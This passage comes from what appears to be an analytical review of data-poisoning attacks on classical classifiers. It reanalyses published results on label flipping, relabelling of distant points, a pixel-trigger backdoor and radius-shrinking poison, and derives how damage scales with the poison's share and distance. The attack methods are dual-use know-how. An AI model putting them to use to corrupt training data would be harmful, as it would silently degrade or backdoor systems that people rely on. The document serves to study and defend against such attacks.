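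The balance point also helps settle a disagreement about cross-entropy. Earlier work called it sensitive to label noise because it isn't symmetric, but *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) argues that it is robust to symmetric flips. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the best output is (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ, which is on the same side of one half as η. But the paper's claim that this robustness holds for any network architecture is too strong. Logistic regression is a network without hidden layers trained with cross-entropy, and the four-point example is a counterexample. A very flexible network trained on limited data can also fit the flipped labels instead of the underlying probabilities.

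Stopping training early can therefore limit the damage, provided the network has learned the true pattern before it memorises many flipped labels. Two networks with the same architecture and the same poison can also have quite different internals if one trained for longer. Before memorisation, flipped examples should mostly lie among their true class in the hidden layers. Further training can move them towards the class on their false label, as it did with the single poison image in the fully trained network of Shafahi and colleagues.

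## What have controlled experiments on poisoned simple classifiers found?

In two studies, Paracha and colleagues in the Birmingham group compared six kinds of classifier and tried to link each classifier's loss of accuracy to changes inside it. In the first, they flipped labels at random in four security datasets. In the second, they relabelled points far from the decision boundary in three datasets with more than two classes. Both studies later appeared in the *International Journal of Information Security*, with the same headline losses in the abstracts of 2024 and 2025. The group published enough numbers for readers to check many of its conclusions, and several of those conclusions don't match its own tables.

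### Random flips in security data

Paracha and colleagues ran the random-flip study on four two-class datasets: BotDroid (1,367 records), UNSW-NB15 (82,332), CTU-13 (92,212) and CIC-IDS-2017 (692,703). For each dataset, they trained all six kinds of classifier on clean data, using a simple perceptron as the neural network. They then flipped 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the labels and retrained the classifiers. They assumed an attacker who can change labels but knows nothing about the model.

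They concluded that trees are the most vulnerable and forests the least. At ρ = 15% on UNSW-NB15, the tree lost 15.0 points of accuracy and its false positive rate rose by 14.9 points. The forest lost 8.5 points there and 5.2 on BotDroid. They ranked nearest neighbours second most vulnerable, which lost 15.5 points on BotDroid at ρ = 25%. They described the support vector machine and naive Bayes as barely affected on datasets with regular features, and the perceptron as erratic.

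Their attack success rates are less tidy. Each cell below gives the rate at ρ = 10% and then at ρ = 25%.

| Classifier | BotDroid | UNSW-NB15 | CTU-13 | CIC-IDS-2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.13, 0.33 | 0.16, 0.39 | 0.16, 0.39 | 0.14, 0.39 |
| Random forest | 0.065, 0.22 | 0.06, 0.28 | 0.03, 0.35 | 0.02, 0.27 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.021, 0.33 | 0.02, 0.22 | 0.02, 0.35 | 0.02, 0.33 |
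| Support vector machine | 0.29, 0.33 | 0.071, 0.15 | −0.08, −0.06 | 0.33, 0.36 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.29, 0.33 | 0.071, 0.15 | −0.08, −0.06 | 0.33, 0.36 |
| Perceptron | 0.11, 0.52 | −0.4, −0.08 | 0.12, 0.03 | 0.26, 0.34 |

The results support the comparison between trees and forests, as the forest has the lower success rate in all 20 combinations of dataset and poisoning rate. The claim about support vector machines and naive Bayes is poorly supported. On BotDroid, which Paracha and colleagues describe as their most regular dataset, both have a success rate of 0.29 at ρ = 10%, more than twice the tree's. On CIC-IDS-2017, the rate for both goes from 0.33 at ρ = 10% to 0.03 at 15%, −0.007 at 20% and 0.36 at 25%. The tables give one value per setting and no error bars, so some of these swings may be due to chance.

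The rows for the support vector machine and naive Bayes are identical on every dataset and at every rate, making 20 matching pairs. Two methods this different could agree occasionally, but they are very unlikely to agree 20 times. One set of results may have been entered under both names, in which case at least one of the two classifiers has no reported success rates. Paracha kept the matching rows in the thesis.

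The negative values are also puzzling, because Paracha and colleagues define the success rate as the share of poisoned samples that the model misclassifies, and a share can't be negative. In the outlier study they use the same term for a fall in accuracy. Nearest neighbours with *k* = 3 went from 94.73% to 78.94% on one dataset, and they call the difference, 15.79%, the attack success rate. If the random-flip tables record something similar, a negative value means that the poisoned model was more accurate than the clean one. The thesis prints all 19 negative values without their minus signs. Its readers would therefore take the perceptron's −0.4 on UNSW-NB15 for one of the attack's greatest successes, although poisoning may have improved the model's accuracy.

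The reported figures for one large drop in accuracy are consistent with each other. Between ρ = 20% and 25%, apparently on CIC-IDS-2017, the support vector machine lost 35.1 points of accuracy while its false positive rate rose by 74 points and its recall by 33.1. If 36% of the records are malicious, as the naive Bayes table implies, those changes should lower accuracy by 0.64 × 74 − 0.36 × 33.1, or about 35.4 points. Paracha and colleagues call this overfitting. But the rise in both recall and false positives means that the decision boundary shifted and the model began to label most traffic malicious, which could also happen to a model that fits its training data badly.

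### Nearest neighbours against the vote formula

Nearest neighbours allow the sharpest test, because the binomial formula from the previous section predicts how often flipped labels should reverse a vote. Paracha and colleagues report accuracy for several values of *k*, and the table below shows the points of accuracy lost on the three datasets where clean accuracy was above 96%. The last two columns give the formula's prediction at the stated rate and at the stated rate divided by 0.75.

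| Stated ρ | *k* | BotDroid | CTU-13 | CIC-IDS-2017 | Predicted at ρ | Predicted at ρ/0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 15% | 3 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 10.9 | 6.1 | 10.4 |
| 15% | 5 | 6.8 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| 15% | 15 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 3 | 28.3 | 25.8 | 26.1 | 15.6 | 25.9 |
| 25% | 5 | 26.0 | 21.4 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 21.0 |
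| 25% | 15 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 1.7 | 8.8 |

At ρ = 10%, the losses are about what independent flips should cause, but at 15% and 25% they are much larger. At 25%, BotDroid loses 28 points with *k* = 3 and 8 points with *k* = 15, while the formula predicts losses of 16 and 2 points.

Flipped labels in the test set don't explain this. If a quarter of the test labels were false, a classifier that predicted every true class would score about 75%, but with *k* = 15 accuracy is between 87% and 91% on these datasets.

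True poisoning rates of 20% and 33% fit far better than the stated 15% and 25%. On CTU-13 and CIC-IDS-2017, the predictions at 20% and 33% are within a point of nearly every loss in the table. The thesis describes a split of 75% for training and 25% for testing. If the group counted 15% or 25% of the whole dataset but flipped all of those labels in the training portion, the true rates would be 0.15/0.75 = 20% and 0.25/0.75 = 33%. But the same mistake at a stated 10% would give 13.3%, and those rows fit 10% better. This explanation is an inference from the printed numbers, and the cause of the excess remains open.

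Raising *k* clearly helped, whatever the true rates were. Paracha and colleagues say so, and it is among the best-supported findings in the study. Because the loss depends on *k*, "nearest neighbours" has no single place in a ranking. The headline loss of 15.5 points on BotDroid matches none of the four values of *k* in the table, falling between the losses for *k* = 5 (26.0 points) and *k* = 10 (9.7 points).

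The nearest-neighbour results count against another of the study's conclusions, that noise in a dataset makes poison more damaging. Paracha and colleagues describe UNSW-NB15 as the most irregular dataset, and clean accuracy on it with *k* = 3 was only 81.6%. At a stated ρ of 25%, accuracy fell by 17.1 points, the smallest loss of the four datasets. This isn't surprising, because a flipped vote can correct a wrong prediction as well as spoil a right one, and when more predictions are wrong, there are more to correct.

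### Changes inside the other models

Paracha and colleagues examined feature use by replacing the original features with a few principal components and reporting scores for three of them. Flipping labels does not change the components, so scores from clean and poisoned models are comparable as long as the training records are the same.

For the support vector machine, the three scores look like the absolute values of a weight vector of length 1, as explained earlier. The minimum angles below depend on that inference, but the margin scores come directly from the study.

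| Dataset | Turn at ρ = 10% | Turn at ρ = 15% | Margin score: clean, 10%, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotDroid | 12° | 26° | 0.008, 0.00047, 0.006 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 33° | 44° | 0.00010, 0.00015, 0.000019 |
| CTU-13 | 4° | 22° | 0.000007, 0.00002, 0.0000003 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 39° | 30° | 0.00003, 0.000015, 0.000018 |

Paracha and colleagues describe the effect of poisoning on the margin and the feature scores as minimal. But the margin on BotDroid shrinks to a seventeenth of its clean value and then mostly recovers, and on CTU-13 it nearly triples and then falls to about 1/67 of that larger value. In the text, they illustrate the margin's stability with a change from 0.0017 to 0.0013, but neither number is in their table. They also say that the clean and poisoned models rank the features in the same order except on UNSW-NB15. But the order also changes on CTU-13 at ρ = 15% and on CIC-IDS-2017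 at both rates, although the top feature stays the same.

These margin scores may be too unstable to be informative. Paracha and colleagues call them "minimum" margins, which suggests they measure the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. With overlapping classes and tens of thousands of points, some point will lie almost on the boundary by chance, and a slight shift in the boundary will make a different point the nearest. This would explain why the three large datasets have tiny scores even before poisoning. The width of the soft margin would have been a more stable measure.

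The angles don't correspond to the damage either. On CTU-13, the boundary turned by at least 22 degrees at ρ = 15%, and the success rate was −0.07. On BotDroid, it turned by at least 12 degrees at ρ = 10%, and the success rate was 0.29. This mismatch may be partly because the group seems to have calculated the feature scores on models with a reduced set of features and the success rates on models with all of them.

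For decision trees, poisoning made the importance scores more even, as the theory of random flips predicts. By ρ = 10%, the gap between the highest and lowest of the three scores had fallen from 0.88 to 0.43 on BotDroid, from 0.21 to 0.02 on UNSW-NB15, from 0.30 to 0.14 on CTU-13 and from 0.14 to 0.05 on CIC-IDS-2017. Raising ρ to 15% changed no gap by more than 0.01, although the tree's success rates were 1.7 to 2.1 times as high as at 10%. The scores therefore reflected the initial change in the tree but not the further damage. The theory predicts further narrowing from 10% to 15%. On BotDroid, the gap should fall from 0.88 to 0.56 at 10% and 0.43 at 15% if the extra importance spreads evenly over the three components.

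The naive Bayes table is the least informative. Its "class probabilities" are the shares of the two labels in the training set, which random flips push towards one half. On CIC-IDS-2017, they go from 0.64 and 0.36 on clean data to 0.61 and 0.39 at ρ = 10%, and 0.58 and 0.42 at 15%. Paracha and colleagues infer from these small changes that the model's decisions stayed the same, but class shares don't show where the boundary lies. The table is more useful as a check on the poisoning rate. At a true ρ of 15%, the larger share should be 0.60 on CIC-IDS-2017 and 0.55 on CTU-13. The reported values are 0.58 and 0.54, which fit a ρ of 20%, and the neighbour results suggest the same rate.

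### Relabelling points far from the boundary

In the outlier study, Paracha and colleagues chose which labels to corrupt instead of drawing them at random. The attacker knows the training data and the type of classifier but not its settings. The attacker first trains a surrogate of the same type and uses it to score how far each training point lies from the decision boundary. The attacker then changes the points' labels to another class, farthest first, until reaching the chosen poisoning rate, again between 5% and 25%. The victim trains on the poisoned data. This study used a multilayer perceptron in place of the simple perceptron.

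The three datasets were IRIS, measurements of flowers from three species; MNIST, 70,000 images of the ten handwritten digits; and ISIC, 603 skin lesions in four classes.

This time trees and forests were the most resilient. At ρ = 15% on IRIS, the tree lost 12.3 points of accuracy and the forest 17.5, compared with 22.8 for nearest neighbours and 56.1 for naive Bayes. At 25%, the tree lost 31.6 points on IRIS, compared with 40.4 for nearest neighbours. It also lost 15.2 points on MNIST and 17.9 on ISIC. These losses are at least as large as the tree's losses in the random-flip study, where it was the most vulnerable classifier, so its rank improved because other classifiers did worse.

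The comparison is also not fully direct, because the data were poisoned separately for each type of classifier. "Distance" means the raw score for a support vector machine or a multilayer perceptron, the distance to the farthest of the nearest neighbours for a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the depth at which a point ends up for a tree. But a point deep in a tree took many splits to separate from other classes, so it may well lie close to a boundary. The attack on trees could therefore have relabelled quite different points from the attack on support vector machines.

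IRIS is a weak basis for ranking these classifiers. The losses at ρ = 15% for the tree, the forest and nearest neighbours correspond almost exactly to 7, 10 and 13 flowers out of 57. If the test set did have 57 flowers, the losses of the "resilient" forest and the "most affected" nearest neighbours differ by only three flowers. The table that varies *k* seems to come from a different test set, of about 38 flowers. In that table, nearest neighbours lost only 5.4 points at ρ = 15% with *k* = 5, less than half the tree's loss, and no more than 13.2 points with any *k*.

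ISIC has a different problem, which is that a model can score well without finding any cancers. In a later experiment on the same data, Paracha reports a test set of 151 lesions, of which 115 were benign, so a model that labelled every lesion benign would be 76% accurate. Nearest neighbours scored between 70% and 82% on clean data and between 65% and 77% at ρ = 25%. Because these scores are close to that baseline, the small losses on ISIC are little reassurance. The forest started above the baseline, at 87%, and fell to 61%, a bigger loss than the tree's.

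In the naive Bayes model for IRIS, the middle class's share of the labels dropped from 0.35 to 0.25 at ρ = 10%, while the other two gained 0.03 and 0.06. This would be expected if nearly all the relabelled flowers came from one species, which would then have lost more than a quarter of its examples. Selecting flowers to relabel by distance can concentrate the poison in this way. That concentration would help explain why accuracy fell so far for naive Bayes, which summarises each class by a mean and a variance. Its accuracy was apparently about 37% at ρ = 15%, close to guessing among three species, and was back up to 56% at 25%.

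In the random-flip study, the nearest-neighbour tables for MNIST and CTU-13 have 12 of their 16 accuracies in common to two decimal places, including all those for *k* = 5, 10 and 15. The shared values probably belong to CTU-13, where accuracy at ρ = 25% rises steadily from 72.0% to 87.5% as *k* grows. On MNIST, accuracy would drop from 85.3% at *k* = 3 to 76.1% at *k* = 5 before rising again. The thesis repeats the twelve entries.

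The other table gives a "variance" for each model, which Paracha and colleagues interpret as its sensitivity to poison. On MNIST, most of the values are close to 8.25, which is also the variance of the numbers 0 to 9 when all are equally common. The table may well record the spread of the predicted digits. If it does, renumbering the classes would change the results. The ISIC values for nearest neighbours and the decision tree are also identical at all three poisoning rates shown.

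They also argue that more classes soften the effect of poison, because MNIST, with ten classes, degraded more steadily than IRIS or ISIC. This is plausible, but MNIST is also more than 100 times as large as either of the others, and three datasets are too few to separate the effect of class count from that of size. The evidence that MNIST has "strong" relations between its features is even weaker, because it consists of a correlation of 0.009 with a p-value of 0.014. The low p-value means that the correlation is probably not exactly zero, but it is still negligible.

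### How the group rated each parameter

Both studies end with a table that rates how strongly poison affects each property of a classifier. "Inverse" means that a higher value reduces the damage.

| Classifier | Property | Random flips | Distant points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Margin | Minimal | Minimal |
| Support vector machine | Decision boundary | Minimal | Minimal |
| Support vector machine | Feature importance | Minimal | Minimal |
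| Decision tree | Feature importance | High | Minimal |
| Decision tree | Asymmetric feature space | High | High |
| Nearest neighbours | Decision boundary | High | High |
| Nearest neighbours | Number of neighbours | Inverse | Inverse |
| Naive Bayes | Decision boundary | Minimal | High |
| Naive Bayes | Class probabilities | Minimal | High |
| Random forest | Number of trees | Inverse | Inverse |
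| Random forest | Feature importance | Not rated | Minimal |
| Perceptron | Weights | High | High |

The ratings have no stated thresholds, and the evidence for them varies a lot. Each study gives a full table of results for the effect of the number of neighbours, but there is no such table for the effect of the number of trees or the change in the perceptron's weights. The effect of the number of trees is at least reasonable on theoretical grounds. The "minimal" ratings for the support vector machine conflict with the turns and margins in the random-flip study.

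They are also hard to reconcile with the later experiment on skin lesions. Paracha first applied adversarial training, which adds deliberately perturbed examples to the training set, and then used the outlier attack at ρ = 10%. The support vector machine lost about 50 points of accuracy and the neural network about 2. The outlier study had found both models fairly insensitive to the same attack.

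The scores support the change in the rating for tree importance. At ρ = 10%, random flips cut the top score on BotDroid from 0.90 to 0.61, while the outlier attack cut it only from 0.90 to 0.87 on IRIS. This is probably because a fully grown tree needs many extra splits to fit scattered flips, but only a few to separate a group of neighbouring points. ISIC is an exception, because the second component's score rose from 0.28 to 0.38 and overtook the first.

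### The "optimal" poisoning rate

Paracha and colleagues conclude from both studies that an attacker should poison 10% to 15% of the data. In the random-flip study, they argue that poisoning 5% has little effect, that performance drops suddenly between 10% and 15%, and that higher rates cause overfitting and are easy to notice. In the outlier study, they recommend 10% against parametric classifiers, such as naive Bayes, and 15% against the rest.

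Neither study supports a best poisoning rate. Finding one would require balancing damage against the chance of detection, and Paracha and colleagues didn't run a detector or set a level of damage at which a victim would notice. They also state that 50% poisoning leads to overfitting, but their experiments stopped at 25%.

The sudden drop may partly come from how the group counted the poison. If the stated rates of 10% and 15% were really 10% and 20%, the step between them was twice as big as it looks. For nearest neighbours, the vote formula would then explain the drop without any special threshold. With *k* = 3, it predicts losses of 2.8 points at 10%, 10.4 at 20% and 25.9 at 33%, which grow smoothly but at an increasing rate.

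### Two studies from 2026

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* is smaller but easier to interpret. Khan and Abusaqer used 8,000 training and 2,000 test images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They trained logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a forest of 100 trees. In one attack, they gave randomly chosen images a random wrong label. In the other, they planted a backdoor by adding a white 3 × 3 pixel square to the bottom right corner of some images and labelling them as class 0. The attack success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to class 0 once they carry the square.

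| Dataset | Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Points lost to flips at ρ = 5%, 10%, 20% | Points lost to backdoor at ρ = 5% | Backdoor success at ρ = 5% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05 | 2.40, 4.15, 7.05 | −0.05 | 98.56 |
| MNIST | Linear support vector machine | 84.00 | 2.75, 3.55, 4.95 | 0.70 | 99.61 |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.75 | −0.05 | 100 |
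| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95 | 1.90, 3.20, 5.00 | 0.65 | 96.67 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear support vector machine | 76.65 | 5.15, 6.60, 6.00 | 0.50 | 99.28 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.00 | 99.22 |

Label flips barely lowered the forest's accuracy, and the losses are small enough to be chance. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, and each of the 2,000 test images accounts for 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. The linear models lost 5 to 7 points at ρ = 20%, which is too much to dismiss as chance.

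Flips at a given rate are also milder with ten classes than in the Birmingham security data. At ρ = 20%, about 80% of the images that look like a 7 still have the label 7, and each of the nine wrong labels gets about 2%. In a two-class problem, the single wrong label gets the full 20%, so it is far more likely to win a vote by chance. This supports the Birmingham group's suggestion that more classes soften the effect, at least when an attacker picks the wrong labels at random. An attacker could avoid this softening by giving all the corrupted images of a 7 the same false label.

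The forest lost its robustness under the backdoor attack. On MNIST, the attack succeeded on every triggered image at all three poisoning rates, and the forest's accuracy never fell by more than half a point. On Fashion-MNIST, the success rate was 99.2% at ρ = 5% and 100% at the higher rates. Across all classifiers and poisoning rates, the success rate ranged from 96.7% to 100%. The largest drop in accuracy was 3.3 points, for the support vector machine on Fashion-MNIST at ρ = 20%.

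The way forests are built helps explain the reversal. When the flips are random, a majority vote can correct individual trees' mistakes, but the white square is the same in every poisoned image, and almost any tree can learn it. If each split considers 28 of the 784 pixels at random, a common default, it has about a 28% chance of including at least one of the nine trigger pixels. Over ten splits, the chance rises to about 96%, so nearly all the trees can share the error.

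Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, tested a forest, gradient boosting, logistic regression and a deep neural network on traffic from internet-connected devices such as cameras and industrial sensors. They used three datasets, each with more than a million records, and four kinds of poison:

- label flipping
- injection of extreme or noisy values
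- synthetic outliers, meaning fabricated samples that don't resemble the rest of the data
- feature impersonation, in which malicious samples take on some of the feature values of benign ones

Label flipping did the most damage, lowering accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression and the neural network lost the most accuracy, while the random forest and gradient boosting had smaller but still notable losses. Injected extreme values and feature impersonation mainly hurt logistic regression and the neural network on one dataset, CICIoT2023. Synthetic outliers had little effect on any model except logistic regression.

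Wulnye and colleagues don't state the poisoning rate, so the 40% loss can't be compared with losses in the other studies. Accuracy on CICIoT2023 should also be read with caution. Without poisoning, the forest was 99.3% accurate but had an F1 score of only 74.2%, and logistic regression was 83.9% accurate with an F1 score of 53.9%. These gaps suggest that even the unpoisoned models handled some rare attack types badly, and an overall loss of accuracy would show little about how poisoning affected the detection of those types.

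### Where the rankings agree

The studies agree most about the random forest, which generally held up better under random or untargeted label flips than the models it was compared with. It beat the single tree throughout the Birmingham security experiments and the linear models in both 2026 studies. These results cover network traffic, digits and clothing, and they fit the theory for scattered flips. One exception is in the Birmingham tables, where the support vector machine has a lower success rate than the forest on UNSW-NB15 and CTU-13 at ρ = 25%, if that row really belongs to the support vector machine. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, mentioned earlier, is another exception.

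The studies disagree about single trees, which came last in the random-flip study and near the top in the outlier study. Paracha and colleagues quote figures from malware experiments by Aryal and colleagues, in which a tree and a forest tied for first place with 96.5% accuracy after poisoning, ahead of nearest neighbours (87.4%), a support vector machine (78.6%) and a perceptron (75.2%). Differences in tree size probably explain some of the disagreement, but the Birmingham papers don't report how large their trees grew.

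Linear classifiers degraded more than forests in both 2026 studies, and the neural network did as badly as logistic regression on device traffic. The Birmingham group concluded nearly the opposite about support vector machines, but the success rates it reported on BotDroid and CIC-IDS-2017 fit the 2026 results better than they fit its conclusion.

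## How does the disruption depend on how much poison there is and where it lies?

Most of the experiments described so far plot damage against the poisoning rate ρ, the corrupt share of the training set. "The amount of poison" can also mean the number of corrupt examples, how far each one lies from the clean examples with the same label, or where the corrupt examples lie relative to the boundary and to each other. An attacker can change one of these four while holding the others fixed, and classifiers don't respond to all of them in the same way.

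### A classifier made of two averages

The nearest-mean classifier stores the average of each class and assigns a new input to the class with the nearer average. Suppose there is one feature, with a mean of 0 for class A and 10 for class B, so the boundary is at 5. If the classes are the same size and 10% of all labels flip at random, the means move to 1 and 9 and the boundary stays at 5.

Now suppose that poison always makes up 10% of the examples labelled A, and all of it lies at position *x*. The mean of class A becomes 0.1*x*, and the boundary moves to (0.1*x* + 10)/2. Poison at 10, where typical members of class B lie, moves the boundary to 5.5. Poison at 50 moves it to 7.5, and poison at −50 moves it to 2.5. If the same 10% is split evenly between 50 and −50, the effects cancel and the boundary stays at 5.

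In general, if poison makes up a share *a* of a class and lies at a distance *d* from that class's clean mean, the boundary shifts by

*ad*/2

The shift in the boundary depends only on the poison's share of the class multiplied by its distance. A share of 1% at 500, 10% at 50 or 50% at 10 would each move the boundary to 7.5. The number of poison examples matters only because it affects the share. Ten poison examples among 90 clean ones make up 10% of the class, but among 990 clean ones they make up 1% and have to lie ten times as far away to do the same damage.

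A larger shift in the boundary can raise the error rate disproportionately. If both classes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the clean error is 0.6%. Moving the boundary by 0.5 raises it by 0.14 percentage points, while moving it by 2.5 raises it by 4.7 points. The second shift is five times as large but adds more than 30 times as much error, because the boundary has reached a part of the feature space with many more examples of class B. If poison makes up 10% of class A and lies beyond 100, it moves the mean of A past the mean of B. The classifier's two sides then swap, and it assigns almost every clean example of class A to class B.

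With a second feature, poison can also rotate the boundary. Suppose the clean class means are (0, 0) and (10, 0), and poison at (0, 50) makes up 10% of class A. The mean of A moves to (0, 5), and the boundary rotates by 27 degrees.

### Moving a few examples far, or a whole class slightly

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, derived the same trade-off between share and distance for a different kind of damage. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. It also gives a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter that answer. For a linear classifier, the radius is the distance from the input to the boundary. The attacker changes the features of training examples from one class but keeps their labels, and tries to shrink the average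 radius of that class's clean test examples.

With one feature, equal class sizes and a squared-error loss, training puts the boundary midway between the class means, so the model behaves like the nearest-mean classifier. If the attacker moves the whole target class a distance ε away from the other class, the boundary moves ε/2 in the same direction, closer to that class's clean test examples. If the attacker moves only a fraction α of the class, by a larger distance ε̃, the boundary moves αε̃/2. Moving a fraction α of the class therefore shifts the boundary as much as moving the whole class α times as far. In the earlier example, moving 10% of class A from 0 to −50 and moving the whole class from 0 to −5 both put the boundary at 2.5.

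Mehra and colleagues state this result only for large perturbations, but their formula for the boundary gives the same trade-off for smaller ones. They also prove that the best attack moves the class directly away from the other one, unless the attacker can push it past the other class. In that case, there is a second local optimum in which the two sides swap.

They then attacked neural networks trained to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs, with the digit 8 and ships as the target classes. They changed no pixel by more than 0.1 in the digits or 0.03 in the photographs. To see whether the boundary had moved, they searched for a small change to each clean test image that would alter the prediction. With the lowest level of smoothing noise, the average size of that change fell from 3.27 to 1.34 for the digit and from 1.75 to 0.13 for ships, so the boundary had moved towards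 the target class, as in the one-feature case. With more noise, the digit's average certified radius halved, from 1.48 to 0.73, while the smoothed model's accuracy on its test images fell only from 99% to 91%.

For comparison, Mehra and colleagues faintly blended other images into the training images. This reduced the average radius for ships from 0.52 to 0.47, whereas the optimised poison reduced it to 0.06. Both attacks had the same cap on pixel changes, so the difference came from the direction in which each attack moved the images.

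The training method mattered just as much. Poison optimised against ordinary training cut accuracy on the target class of photographs from 92.7% to 0.4%. On networks trained with added noise, the same poison cut it only from 88.8% to 88.4%.

### Which data resist poisoning?

The nearest-mean classifier has no protection against distant poison, since one example can move an average as far as the attacker likes. Support vector machines respond differently. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) works out the best possible attack on a simple support vector machine with one feature. The paper expresses the budget ε as a percentage of the clean data, so ε = 3% corresponds to ρ = 2.9%.

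They assume two equally common, normally distributed classes with the same standard deviation σ and a distance γ between their means. The classifier's weight can only be 1 or −1, so poison can either shift the boundary or swap the two sides. The attacker can place poison anywhere between −*u* and *u*. Suya and colleagues prove that the best attack uses only the two ends of this range, each with the label of the class on the opposite side. If the boundary shifts by *s* without a swap, the error is

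½Φ((2*s* − γ)/2σ) + ½Φ((−2*s* − γ)/2σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value.

The shift *s* depends on the budget and on how many clean examples lie near the margin, but not on the poison's distance *u*. The hinge loss rises at a constant rate on the wrong side of the margin, so a distant poison point pulls the boundary no harder than a nearby one. Distance does affect whether the two sides swap. If they stay as they are, the poison adds about ε(1 + *u*) to the loss, and swapping them lowers the total loss once this amount exceeds the extra loss on the clean data.

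The nearest-mean example, moved so that its centre is at 0, has class means of −5 and 5 and a standard deviation of 2. At ε = 3%, the boundary shifts by 1.0 and the error rises from 0.6% to 1.2%. At ε = 10%, the boundary shifts by 2.3 and the error is 4.5%. If the attacker can place poison as far out as 50, the two sides swap at about ε = 11.7%, and the error jumps from 5.5% to 99.4%. The change would probably be less abrupt in a real support vector machine, which, unlike this model, can also shrink its weight gradually.

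For data with any number of features, Suya and colleagues prove an upper limit on the poisoned model's error. With the hinge loss, it is

clean loss + ε(1 + *S*)

where *S* is the width of the region open to the attacker, measured along the clean model's weight vector. The proof uses the fact that training minimises the total loss, so the poisoned model's total can't be higher than the clean model's total on the same data. The hinge loss is also never smaller than the error rate. The limit is useful only when ε*S* is small. At ε = 3% and *S* = 50, it exceeds 100%.

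The theory suggests two ratios for comparing datasets. One divides the distance between the class means by the spread within the classes, and the other divides the same distance by *S*. Suya and colleagues ran several of the strongest known attacks on linear support vector machines at ε = 3% and reported the most damaging result for each dataset.

| Dataset | Clean error (%) | Rise in error (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ *S* |
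|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam) | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The same poisoning budget did more than ten times as much damage to the Enron spam filter as to the classifier for digits 1 and 7. Clean error predicts such differences poorly. Removing the Enron emails nearest the boundary cut the clean error from 2.9% to 0.2%, but the filter remained just as vulnerable. The two ratios predict the damage much better, though seven datasets can establish only a correlation. The result for Adult also depends on calculating the ratios from correctly classified test examples. When Suya and colleagues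 used all the test examples, the ratios tracked Adult's final error instead of the rise in error.

### The share needed to reach a particular model

An attacker may have a specific poisoned model in mind. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much poison it takes to make training end there. Training stops where the gradients of the loss balance, so the target parameters *w* have to satisfy

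(1 − ρ) g_clean(*w*) + ρ g_poison(*w*) = 0

where each *g* is an average gradient at *w*. The clean data pull the model away from the target, and the poison has to pull it back equally hard.

The necessary share depends on how hard one poison point can pull. In least-squares regression there is no limit, so any share is enough if the attacker can choose extreme values. In logistic regression, the pull towards larger weights in the direction of *w* has a maximum. If *t* is the model's score for a point multiplied by its label, this pull is *t*/(1 + eᵗ), which peaks at about 0.28 when *t* is about 1.28. A point farther out already has a high score for its label, so the model has little left to learn from it. The attacker therefore needs at least

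⟨*w*, g_clean(*w*)⟩ / 0.28

poison points per clean point. If this number is negative, any positive share is enough, provided that feature values are unlimited.

Suppose every clean example lies exactly 5 units from the boundary on the correct side, and the attacker wants to reverse the classifier. A reversed model with a weight of −0.2 requires 2.6 poison points per clean point, and they must lie about 6 units from the boundary. A weight of −0.02 requires only 0.19 poison points per clean point, but at about 64 units, and a weight of −0.002 requires 0.018 at about 640 units. All three models misclassify every clean example. For the two smaller weights, the number of poison points per clean point multiplied by their distance is about 12. Lu and colleagues describe their threshold as a phase transition, which is accurate for a single target model. But an attacker who only wants to cause errors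 can settle for another harmful model with a lower threshold, so there need not be a sharp threshold for harm.

Their comparison of two attacks on handwritten digits also shows that the size of a parameter change is a poor predictor of the damage. Adding 3% poison to logistic regression's training data moved its parameter vector by 2.45 times the vector's original length and lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. A direct attack that overwrote the parameters moved the vector by only half its original length but lowered accuracy by 22.6 points. Two neural networks lost 1.1 to 1.5 points to poison and 20 to 25 points to direct changes of a similar or smaller size. A direct attack can move the parameters in the most harmful direction, while poison can move them only where training takes them.

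### The fewest flips that change one prediction

If the attacker wants to change a single prediction, counting poisoned examples is more natural than measuring their share of the training set. Minimum-flip analysis concerns the fewest training labels that have to change before a chosen input gets a chosen label. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) defines this number, *r*, for an attacker who knows that the victim uses a linear classifier but not how the victim trains it. Here, *r* is the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the input the desired label.

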